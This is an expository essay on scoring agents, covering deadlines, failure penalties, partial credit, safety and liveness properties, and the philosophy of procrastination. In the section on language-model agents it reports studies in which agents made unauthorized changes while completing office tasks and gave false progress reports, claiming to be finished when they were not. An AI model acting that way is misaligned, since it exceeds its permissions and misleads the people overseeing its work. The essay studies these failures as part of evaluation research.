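When the user doesn't know the deadline, Graham and colleagues score a solution found at time t by the probability that the deadline is later than t. If the user knows only the average time available, κ, they recommend the score e^(−t/κ). Averaged over the ten problems, X scores e^(−100/κ) and Y scores 0.5e^(−40/κ), so X is better if κ is above about 87 seconds. This score depends little on what would have happened after the limit. If κ is 87 seconds and Y would have solved the other five problems just after 300 seconds, those solutions would add less than 0.02 to its score.

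The choice of score can make a large difference. When Graham and colleagues applied several such scores to one track of the 2021 SAT Competition, each produced a different top three. They also used one score to choose a logic solver's settings and another to evaluate them. In the worst case, the chosen settings achieved 37 percent less utility than the best ones.

At IPC 2023, the International Planning Competition, one track gave a planner one point for a solution within a second, nothing for a failure, and

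1 − log(T)/log(300)

for a solution after T seconds. X would earn 1.93 points in total and Y 1.77. With a limit of 200 seconds in place of 300, Y would win by 1.52 to 1.31, although both planners would still solve the same problems in the same times. IPC 2023's *Learning Track* used a limit of 1,800 seconds in a similar formula, which would put X ahead by 3.86 to 2.54 if Y solved nothing more.

The limit also affects which runs count as failures. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, language-model agents' measured capability changes when evaluators let them use more compute. A failure at one limit is therefore weak evidence that the agent could not have succeeded with a higher one.

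### The price of failure

An agent that chooses between risky plans faces the same scoring problem before it acts. If costs accumulate until the agent reaches the goal, and every plan might fail to reach it, every plan can have an infinite expected cost. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes a finite penalty for failure when the agent can assign one. When it cannot, as with climbers who might die on Mount Everest, the agent first maximizes its chance of success and uses cost only to choose between plans that are equally likely to succeed.

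Suppose the parcel robot has a 99 percent chance of success on a route that takes 60 minutes, and a 98 percent chance on one that takes 20. If success always comes first, it takes the slow route. With a penalty of D minutes for a failure, it should take the slow route only if

0.99 × 60 + 0.01D < 0.98 × 20 + 0.02D,

which means that D must be above 3,980 minutes, or about 66 hours.

A fixed penalty for failure can make a small chance of success score worse than giving up. If the penalty is 100 and the only remaining action costs 10.1 and works one time in ten, trying it has an expected cost of 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, compared with 100 for giving up. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and take the penalty once the expected cost of continuing reaches it.

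Later work combines the chance of success and cost in other ways. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a rule that still puts the chance of success first but also counts the cost of failed runs up to the point where the goal became impossible. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses a score that adds a fixed reward for reaching the goal to a utility that falls as cost rises. An agent using this score can accept a slightly lower chance of success if that greatly reduces the cost.

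### Why distance is a poor measure of progress

An evaluator may want to give an unfinished run some credit for progress. The simplest measure is how much closer the agent has come to its goal, but this can be badly misleading.

Suppose two robots start 100 metres from the laboratory and drive at one metre per second. Robot A drives straight toward the laboratory and gets stuck behind a locked gate ten metres short of it. Robot B backs out of a dead end and has a clear 130-metre road to the laboratory when time runs out.

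| Measure when time runs out | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance left | 10 m | 130 m |
| Progress by distance | 90% | −30% |
| Expected remaining time | Infinite | 130 s |
| Chance of arriving within another 150 s | 0% | 100% |

If a guard would open the gate after ten minutes on average, A's expected remaining time would be 610 seconds, still far longer than B's. But expected remaining time is infinite if the agent has any chance of never arriving, the same flaw as the expected cost of a risky plan. The chance of arriving within a fixed extra time is always between 0 and 1. In a simulation, an evaluator can estimate it by saving the state at the end of the run and letting the agent continue from there many times.

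Distance to the goal can mislead the agent as well as the evaluator. In one test in *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, a vehicle with inertia had to cross a racetrack without hitting anything. The heuristic favoured states near the goal, where the vehicle was usually moving faster and was more likely to crash. LSS-LRTA* followed this heuristic without checking whether the vehicle could still stop, and it often crashed. A new algorithm, SafeRTS, used part of its search time to look for a way to reach a safe state, such as standing still, and never failed in these tests.

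### Goals that an agent achieves in part

When an agent has several goals, it can earn credit for those it achieves. In *Continual On-line Planning as Decision-Theoretic Incremental Heuristic Search*, Lemons, Benton and colleagues give each goal a reward that shrinks from the moment the goal arrives. If a goal arrives at time a with a reward of v and loses d per unit of time, achieving it at time t earns

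R = v − d(t − a),

until the reward reaches zero. The agent's score is the sum of the rewards it collects minus the cost of its actions.

Suppose a delivery is worth 50 points when the request arrives and loses 0.1 points per second, while the drive takes 100 seconds and subtracts 20 points. If the robot leaves s seconds after the request, it gains 50 − 0.1(s + 100) − 20 = 20 − 0.1s points. After 200 seconds, it should no longer set out, so an undelivered parcel may result from a correct decision. But this score gives no credit for partial progress, so a robot that has driven most of the way when the reward reaches zero loses points for driving and earns none.

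Researchers in agent programming have tried to measure progress within a single goal. Zhou, van der Torre and Zhang used logic to define when an outcome satisfies part of a goal. If the goal is to have the parcel in the laboratory and the door locked, delivering the parcel satisfies one part. This approach identifies which parts the agent has achieved, but not how much each is worth.

Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith (2012) proposed numerical measures instead. In their example, agents rescuing civilians from a dangerous area may have cleared none, some or all of it. The designer still has to choose the right quantity to measure, because clearing 90 percent of the area helps nobody if all the civilians are in the other 10 percent.

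Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, estimate how complete a goal is from the resources it needs and the effects it should have. Resources alone can be as misleading as distance. If a delivery normally uses 100 units of energy, a robot that has used 90 while driving in circles would appear nearly finished. Checking the effects as well can expose the mistake.

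### Partial credit in tests of language-model agents

Many benchmarks for language-model agents divide a task into requirements. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, reports both an agent's success rate and the share of requirements it meets. An agent succeeds at a task only if it meets every requirement. Some requirements depend on others, and an agent that fails one also fails all those that depend on it. In a chain of four requirements, an agent that fails the first scores 0, while one that fails only the last scores 0.75.

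An agent can meet most of the requirements in a set of tasks yet complete few of the tasks. In *FACET*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on about 6,000 command-line tasks with an average of 22.8 automatic checks each. It passed 89.4 percent of the checks but completed only 20.9 percent of the tasks. Of the failed runs, 54 percent missed just one or two checks. Shi and colleagues warn that the number of failed checks does not show how hard a run would be to repair. One check may cover a critical requirement, and one small error may cause several checks to fail.

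When models' scores are close, their ranking by partial credit can also depend on the judge. *Bank-World* (2026) tested models on banking tasks with AI judges. In multi-turn tasks, an Opus model had the highest rate of complete success with either of two judges. Opus also had the highest average score with one judge, but a Gemini model had the highest with the other, by 0.571 to 0.566. That margin is too small to show which model is better.

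A low partial score doesn't show why an agent failed. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) notes that its partial score does not show whether an agent answered badly or whether it stopped early or gave no answer. The researchers had to record separately how often each agent gave an answer. On tasks with several required outputs, one did so 55 times and the other 48.

Checkpoints within a task can help show where an agent fails. In a security test from *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), they showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed before it had any results from earlier steps to reuse, although it had appeared to be poor at reusing them.

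Evaluators cannot rely on an agent to measure its own progress either. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared language models' progress reports with the actual state of their tasks. Some models reported that they had finished when they had not, and others reported that work remained after they had completed the task. Their reports could also change when their progress had not.

Even a completed task may deserve less than full marks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. In 11.4 percent of runs, the agent achieved the goal but also made changes it had no permission to make. Ambiguous instructions caused much of this. On the 156 tasks with clear instructions, agents made unauthorized changes in 4.1 percent of the runs that achieved the goal.

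### Does partial credit predict full success?

An evaluator might try to estimate how often an agent would complete a whole task from how often it completes each part. The *milestone method* divides the task into ordered stages, starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each, and multiplies the success rates. If an agent passes each of four stages one time in ten, its estimated success rate on the whole task is one in 10,000.

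Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. Its estimates varied less than those from running the whole task, but they were too low for many real-world tasks. The researchers attribute the underestimates to the method's restrictive assumptions. For instance, the method assumes that an agent must pass every milestone, but an agent may find a route around one.

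*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the prediction also depends on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose the agent with a one-in-ten chance at each of four stages can make 20 attempts, each at a single stage. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about 0.15 percent. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is about 13 percent.

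The same problem affects safety tests in which an agent fails every time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four stages and an agent that has failed ten times at each. They ask how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at a confidence level of 97.5 percent. The limit is at least 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Both limits are valid only if the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the test.

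These results are good evidence that partial scores can predict full success only with a model of the task. Partial credit can still help a designer find the stage at which an agent usually fails.

### Good decisions that end badly

An outcome can be a poor guide to whether the agent chose well. In the first example, leaving before the plan was complete saved the parcel robot 390 seconds if the corridor was free and delayed it by 90 seconds if the corridor was blocked. With a 30 percent chance of a free corridor, the robot should leave at once, because doing so saves 54 seconds on average, yet seven times out of ten it will arrive later than if it had waited. With a 10 percent chance, leaving at once is a mistake, even though the robot will sometimes arrive sooner.

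A good decision can also end in failure. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while an ordinary flight has a connection the traveller might miss. The ordinary flight is the rational choice if the jet costs far more than the concert ticket, even if the traveller then misses the concert.

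To judge a decision, an evaluator has to compare the options using what the agent knew or could have found out in the time it had. Sometimes the agent can choose correctly only by luck. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* proves that no algorithm can always avoid failure if it has to act within a fixed time. Suppose an algorithm can examine k states before each move. A designer can build a fork whose two branches look identical for k + 1 states, see which branch the algorithm takes, and put the goal on the other.

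Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019), in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, argue that such forks make a benchmark unreliable, because a single blind choice can determine most of an agent's result. They designed the Airspace benchmark to reduce this effect. An aircraft flies faster at higher altitudes but faces more danger from obstacles, which are absent at the lowest altitudes. The aircraft can change altitude often, so one unlucky choice has little effect on its total time, and it should crash only after several poor decisions. No planner crashed in their tests, so they could compare the planners by speed alone.

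## How should an agent be judged when its goal has no end point?

The aircraft in the Airspace benchmark had a destination, so every flight ended in an arrival or a crash. Many goals have no end point. The parcel robot, for example, must never run into anyone while it is in service, and it must keep going back to the dock for more parcels. An evaluator who watches the robot for a year sees only the first part of its run.

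### What a finite record can show

Programs that are meant to run forever, such as operating systems, raise the same problem. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) describe a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A run has the property if it belongs to the set.

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. For example, once the robot has hit someone, nothing it does later can change that. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies it. If the robot must eventually deliver a certain parcel, a century without a delivery does not show that it has failed, because the delivery could still come the next day. To conclude that it will fail,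 an evaluator needs to know something about the robot beyond the record, such as that it has broken down for good.

| Requirement | Type | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hit anyone | Safety | Yes | No |
| Deliver this parcel eventually | Liveness | No | Yes |
| Return to the dock again and again, for ever | Liveness | No | No |
| Deliver this parcel within an hour | Safety | Yes | Yes |

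Adding a deadline therefore turns a liveness property into a safety property.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Stay on the paths until you reach the laboratory" means never leaving the paths before arriving (safety) and eventually arriving (liveness). To prove this for any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every run except those in S but not in P. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P.

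We still have to show that L is a liveness property. If it were not, some finite beginning would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would be in S but not in P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S.

Safety and liveness need different kinds of proof. A designer can prove safety by showing that every step preserves some condition, such as a minimum distance from people. For liveness, the designer can look for a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of junctions left on the route.

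### Four scores for an endless run

Suppose an agent earns rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … without end. An evaluator could score the run in any of these ways:

- **Fixed horizon:** the sum of the first T rewards.
- **Discounted reward:** r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.
- **Long-run average:** the value that the average of the first t rewards approaches as t grows.
- **Probability of success:** the chance that the run meets a stated condition, such as reaching the goal eventually.

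These scores can rank two agents differently. In an invented example, each delivery earns one point. Robot A makes a delivery at each of the first ten steps, but then its wheels wear out and it delivers only at every tenth step (20, 30 and so on). Robot B spends the first ten steps replacing its wheels. With probability 0.9, the repair works and B makes a delivery at every later step. Otherwise, B never makes a delivery.

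| Expected score | Robot A | Robot B | Better robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total after 15 steps | 10 | 4.5 | A |
| Total after 30 steps | 12 | 18 | B |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | 6.7 | 3.1 | A |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | 18.2 | 81.4 | B |
| Long-run average | 0.1 | 0.9 | B |
| Probability of making deliveries for ever | 1 | 0.9 | A |

Changing the horizon or the discount factor can reverse the ranking, and the task often doesn't determine either value. The long-run average requires neither, but it is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite period. The probability of success doesn't depend on speed, so a robot that made one delivery per century forever would still score 1.

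The scores also differ in how much an evaluator can learn from a finite record. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a "ghost monitor" that tracks which final scores are still possible during a run. With discounted reward, this range shrinks at every step if rewards have a fixed limit, because distant rewards add almost nothing. The monitor will therefore eventually refute any false claim that the score is at least, or at most, a certain value.

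The monitor can never refute either kind of claim about the average response time over an endless run, because the responses still to come could outweigh all those so far. An evaluator who estimates this average from a record has to assume that the future will resemble the past.

Discounted reward is easier to measure, but *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) notes that it cannot in general express goals such as reaching a state eventually or staying safe forever. Suppose the robot earns one point for reaching the laboratory and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A route that gets it there at once with probability 0.95 scores 0.95, while a route that is certain to get it there six steps later scores 0.94. The robot would choose the risky route even if its only goal were to arrive eventually. A higher γ would fix this case, but the robot would still choose the risky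 route if the safe one were long enough.

Long-run averages have a similar problem, which the paper illustrates with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the car goes once and then stays on its usual road for ever, its average reward is the same as if it had never gone. So no choice of rewards for individual steps can give the right behaviour a higher average than never going.

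The paper's solution is a *reward machine*, a small program that records relevant past events. Here it records whether the car has visited the station never, once or more than once, and it can give one point per step while the count is one. The car then gets the highest possible average only if it visits the station exactly once. The paper proves that this approach works for a large class of goals, including staying safe, eventually reaching a state, and returning to it again and again for ever.

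The paper also shows that a learning program can approach the best behaviour for these goals in the limit. But no program can guarantee in general that it will come close with a given level of confidence after a finite amount of practice.

### Avoiding ruin for ever

Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, propose a score that needs neither a horizon nor a discount factor. Their model also counts the agent's thinking time, because the agent and the world run on one clock. In a common theoretical model, the two instead take turns, and each stands still while the other computes. Zimmermann and colleagues represent both the agent and the world as *Moore machines*, which have a finite number of internal states. At every tick, each machine reads an input, moves to its next state and produces an output that depends on that state. The agent's output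 is the world's next input, and vice versa.

A slow agent can therefore do worse than a fast one that chooses the same action, as in the real-time games described earlier. In the turn-taking model, both would get the same result.

Zimmermann and colleagues also replace the goal state with a *repellor*, a state that the agent must avoid for ever. They illustrate this with a game by the mathematician John Conway, in which an "angel" jumps around an infinite grid while a "devil" removes one square per turn. The angel has no destination and wins if it can keep moving for ever. An angel that can move only one square at a time always loses to a devil that plays well, but one that can jump two squares has a strategy for surviving indefinitely.

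In a world with chance events, the agent's score is its probability of never entering the repellor. The paper's main example is an insurance company, whose repellor is running out of money. The company starts with capital u and receives premiums at a constant rate c. Claims arrive at random at an average rate μ, and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/λ. If premiums exceed claims on average, the probability that the company is ever ruined is

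ψ(u) = (μ/(cλ)) × e^((μ/c − λ)u).

With a starting capital of 1, a premium rate of 0.2, a claim rate of 0.5 and a mean claim of 0.2, λ is 5, so

ψ(1) = 0.5/(0.2 × 5) × e^(0.5/0.2 − 5) = 0.5 × e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.041.

The company therefore has about a 96 percent chance of staying in business forever. The risks never end, but it takes in 0.2 per unit of time and pays out only 0.1 on average. As its capital grows, ruin becomes less likely.

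We can also use the formula to compare actions. Suppose the company could spend half its capital to raise its premium rate without attracting more claims. At a rate of 0.3, its probability of ruin would rise to 0.063, so it should keep the money. At a rate of 0.4, the probability would fall to 0.038, so the investment would be worthwhile.

Zimmermann and colleagues also simulated a company from 1990 to 2015 that could keep its capital in cash or invest it in German shares. The company did better at first with cash but was ruined in month 273, whereas with shares it survived all 302 months. The simulation shows how a short horizon can favour the wrong choice. It is weak evidence for investing in shares, because it covers only one period of market history. The company's premiums also covered only half of its expected claims, so without investment income it was certain to be ruined eventually.

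Avoiding ruin forever is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, although the paper calls the probability of survival a "liveness" score. A record can show that the company has been ruined, but not that it will survive forever. An evaluator therefore has to calculate the score from a model, and the figure of 96 percent is correct only if claims keep arriving at the same rate forever.

Zimmermann and colleagues warn that goals of this kind should complement positive goals, not replace them. A parcel robot that never leaves its charger hits nobody and never runs out of power. If its only goal were to avoid these two outcomes, it would get a perfect score without delivering any parcels.

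### Comparing agents across different worlds

An agent may do well in one environment and badly in another. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore define an agent's *loss* in an environment as how far its score falls below the best score that any agent under consideration achieves there. A *Gödel agent* is one whose largest loss across all the environments is as small as possible.

In this invented example, the scores are probabilities of survival at two sites:

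| Agent | Score at quiet site | Score at busy site | Loss at quiet site | Loss at busy site | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-site specialist | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Busy-site specialist | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Generalist | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The Gödel agent is the generalist, although it is not the best at either site. Measuring loss instead of score avoids penalizing an agent for a hopeless environment. If no agent could survive at a third site, all three agents would have a loss of zero there.

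With a finite number of agents and scores between 0 and 1, a Gödel agent always exists, even if there are infinitely many environments. With infinitely many agents, there may be none, just as there is no best time to drink a wine that never stops improving. But we can always find an agent whose largest loss is as close to the lower limit as we like.

The definition doesn't include a method for building such an agent. In a small simulation, Zimmermann and colleagues drew 100,000 random agents of each size and tested them in 500 environments for 100 steps. The smallest achievable loss fell as the number of internal states increased, but each added state eventually reduced it by less. They scored agents by average reward over a fixed horizon, so the simulation did not test the survival score.

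### When is a looping plan correct?

A plan that contains a loop may also run forever. *Foundations for Generalized Planning in Unbounded Stochastic Domains* (Belle and Levesque, 2016) describes a robot that has to fell a tree of unknown thickness. Its plan is to chop, check whether the tree is still standing, and repeat until it falls. This plan works for a tree of any thickness, as long as each chop removes the same amount of wood.

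A correct plan must stop eventually, and it must stop only in a state that satisfies the goal. Computer scientists call the second condition *partial correctness*. Alpern and Schneider classify it as a safety property and eventual stopping as a liveness property.

When actions have random results, "it must stop eventually" can mean several things. A plan might have a fixed limit on its number of steps, stop with probability 1, or merely be able to stop from every point it can reach. The table compares four plans that all stop only at the goal. The first three are based on examples in the paper, with a fair coin.

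| Plan | Is there a fixed limit on the number of steps? | Can it still stop from every point it reaches? | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop until the tree falls | Yes, for any given tree | Yes | 1 |
| Flip a coin until it lands tails | No | Yes | 1 |
| The same, but after one heads the coin always lands heads | No | No | 1/2 |
| Walk until home, starting one step away, with a 1/3 chance of stepping toward home and a 2/3 chance of stepping away | No | Yes | 1/2 |

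Belle and Levesque state that if a plan can still stop from every point it reaches, it stops with probability 1. This is true if the plan and the world have a finite number of states, but the walker on an endless road is a counterexample. Let x be the probability that the walker ever gets home from one step away. The walker either gets home on the next step or ends up two steps away and has to move one step closer twice, so

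x = 1/3 + (2/3)x².

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is correct because the walker tends to drift away from home. Similarly, large enough claims could ruin the insurance company at any time, but the probability that this ever happens is only about 4 percent. In an unbounded world, a designer therefore has to calculate the probability of success, because success may never happen even if it always remains possible.

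Even a probability of 1 does not always mean certainty. In another of Belle and Levesque's examples, a robot has to end up anywhere except its starting point, and the distance it moves varies randomly over a continuous range. Moving exactly zero distance has probability zero but is still possible, so the robot could fail.

### Failing without a wrong moment

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum argues that someone can irrationally fail at a long project without having been irrational at any particular moment. Suppose a man stops baking a cake to listen to the radio. One more millisecond will not spoil the cake, so at each moment he can reasonably keep listening. But if he always does, he will never finish the cake.

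Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, argues that there is no exact last moment when the man should have gone back to baking, because his goal doesn't specify how good the cake must be or when it must be ready. At each moment he is permitted to return to the cake even if he would rather listen. To be rational, he must use some of these permissions, but not any particular one. He was therefore irrational over the afternoon as a whole. On this view, he has to settle for a good enough combination of baking and listening because no best combination exists, not because his ability to calculate is limited.

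The argument holds only if the goal is vague. If the parcel robot needs 20 minutes to reach a laboratory that closes at noon, it has to leave by 11:40, and an evaluator can tell whether it left too late.

In *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, Andreou (2023) objects that a person can be irrational at a moment because of what she is in the middle of doing. Someone can be crossing a street before she reaches the other side. Similarly, someone who keeps putting off writing her book may already be frittering away her life, even if no single hour of delay makes the difference. In *Rational Powers in Interaction*, Tenenbaum (2023) replies that this depends on what happens later. If she soon changes her ways and writes the book, she was never frittering away her life.

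The disagreement matters little for scoring an agent. Andreou accepts that a person may be irrational at a given moment because the longer activity is irrational, so an evaluator would still have to look beyond that moment.

Some projects have no end point. *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination* (Haase, 2023) gives the example of staying faithful to a spouse. Death ends the commitment but is not its aim. Tenenbaum treats such a policy as one long action with active parts and gaps between them. Haase objects that someone with a policy of breaking up fights can follow it perfectly without doing anything if no one nearby is fighting. An evaluator should therefore look at what the agent did when the policy called for action, not how often it acted.

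Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, raises the more practical question of how a principle can guide someone who can check only in hindsight whether he is following it. Tenenbaum holds that an author who procrastinates at first but later adopts a better routine and finishes the book was rational throughout, as far as the book is concerned. But while procrastinating, the author could not know whether he would later find such a routine.

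Tenenbaum replies that more precise guidance is sometimes impossible. A nervous skydiver at the door of a plane has to jump soon enough, but no theory of rationality can specify the exact moment. He adds that people who expect to keep procrastinating should adopt a stricter rule, such as reading ten pages before breakfast every day.

A rule like this makes the project easier to judge while it is going on, because a record of a single morning can show that the reader has broken it. But the rule is stricter than the goal, since a reader who misses a morning may still finish the book in time.
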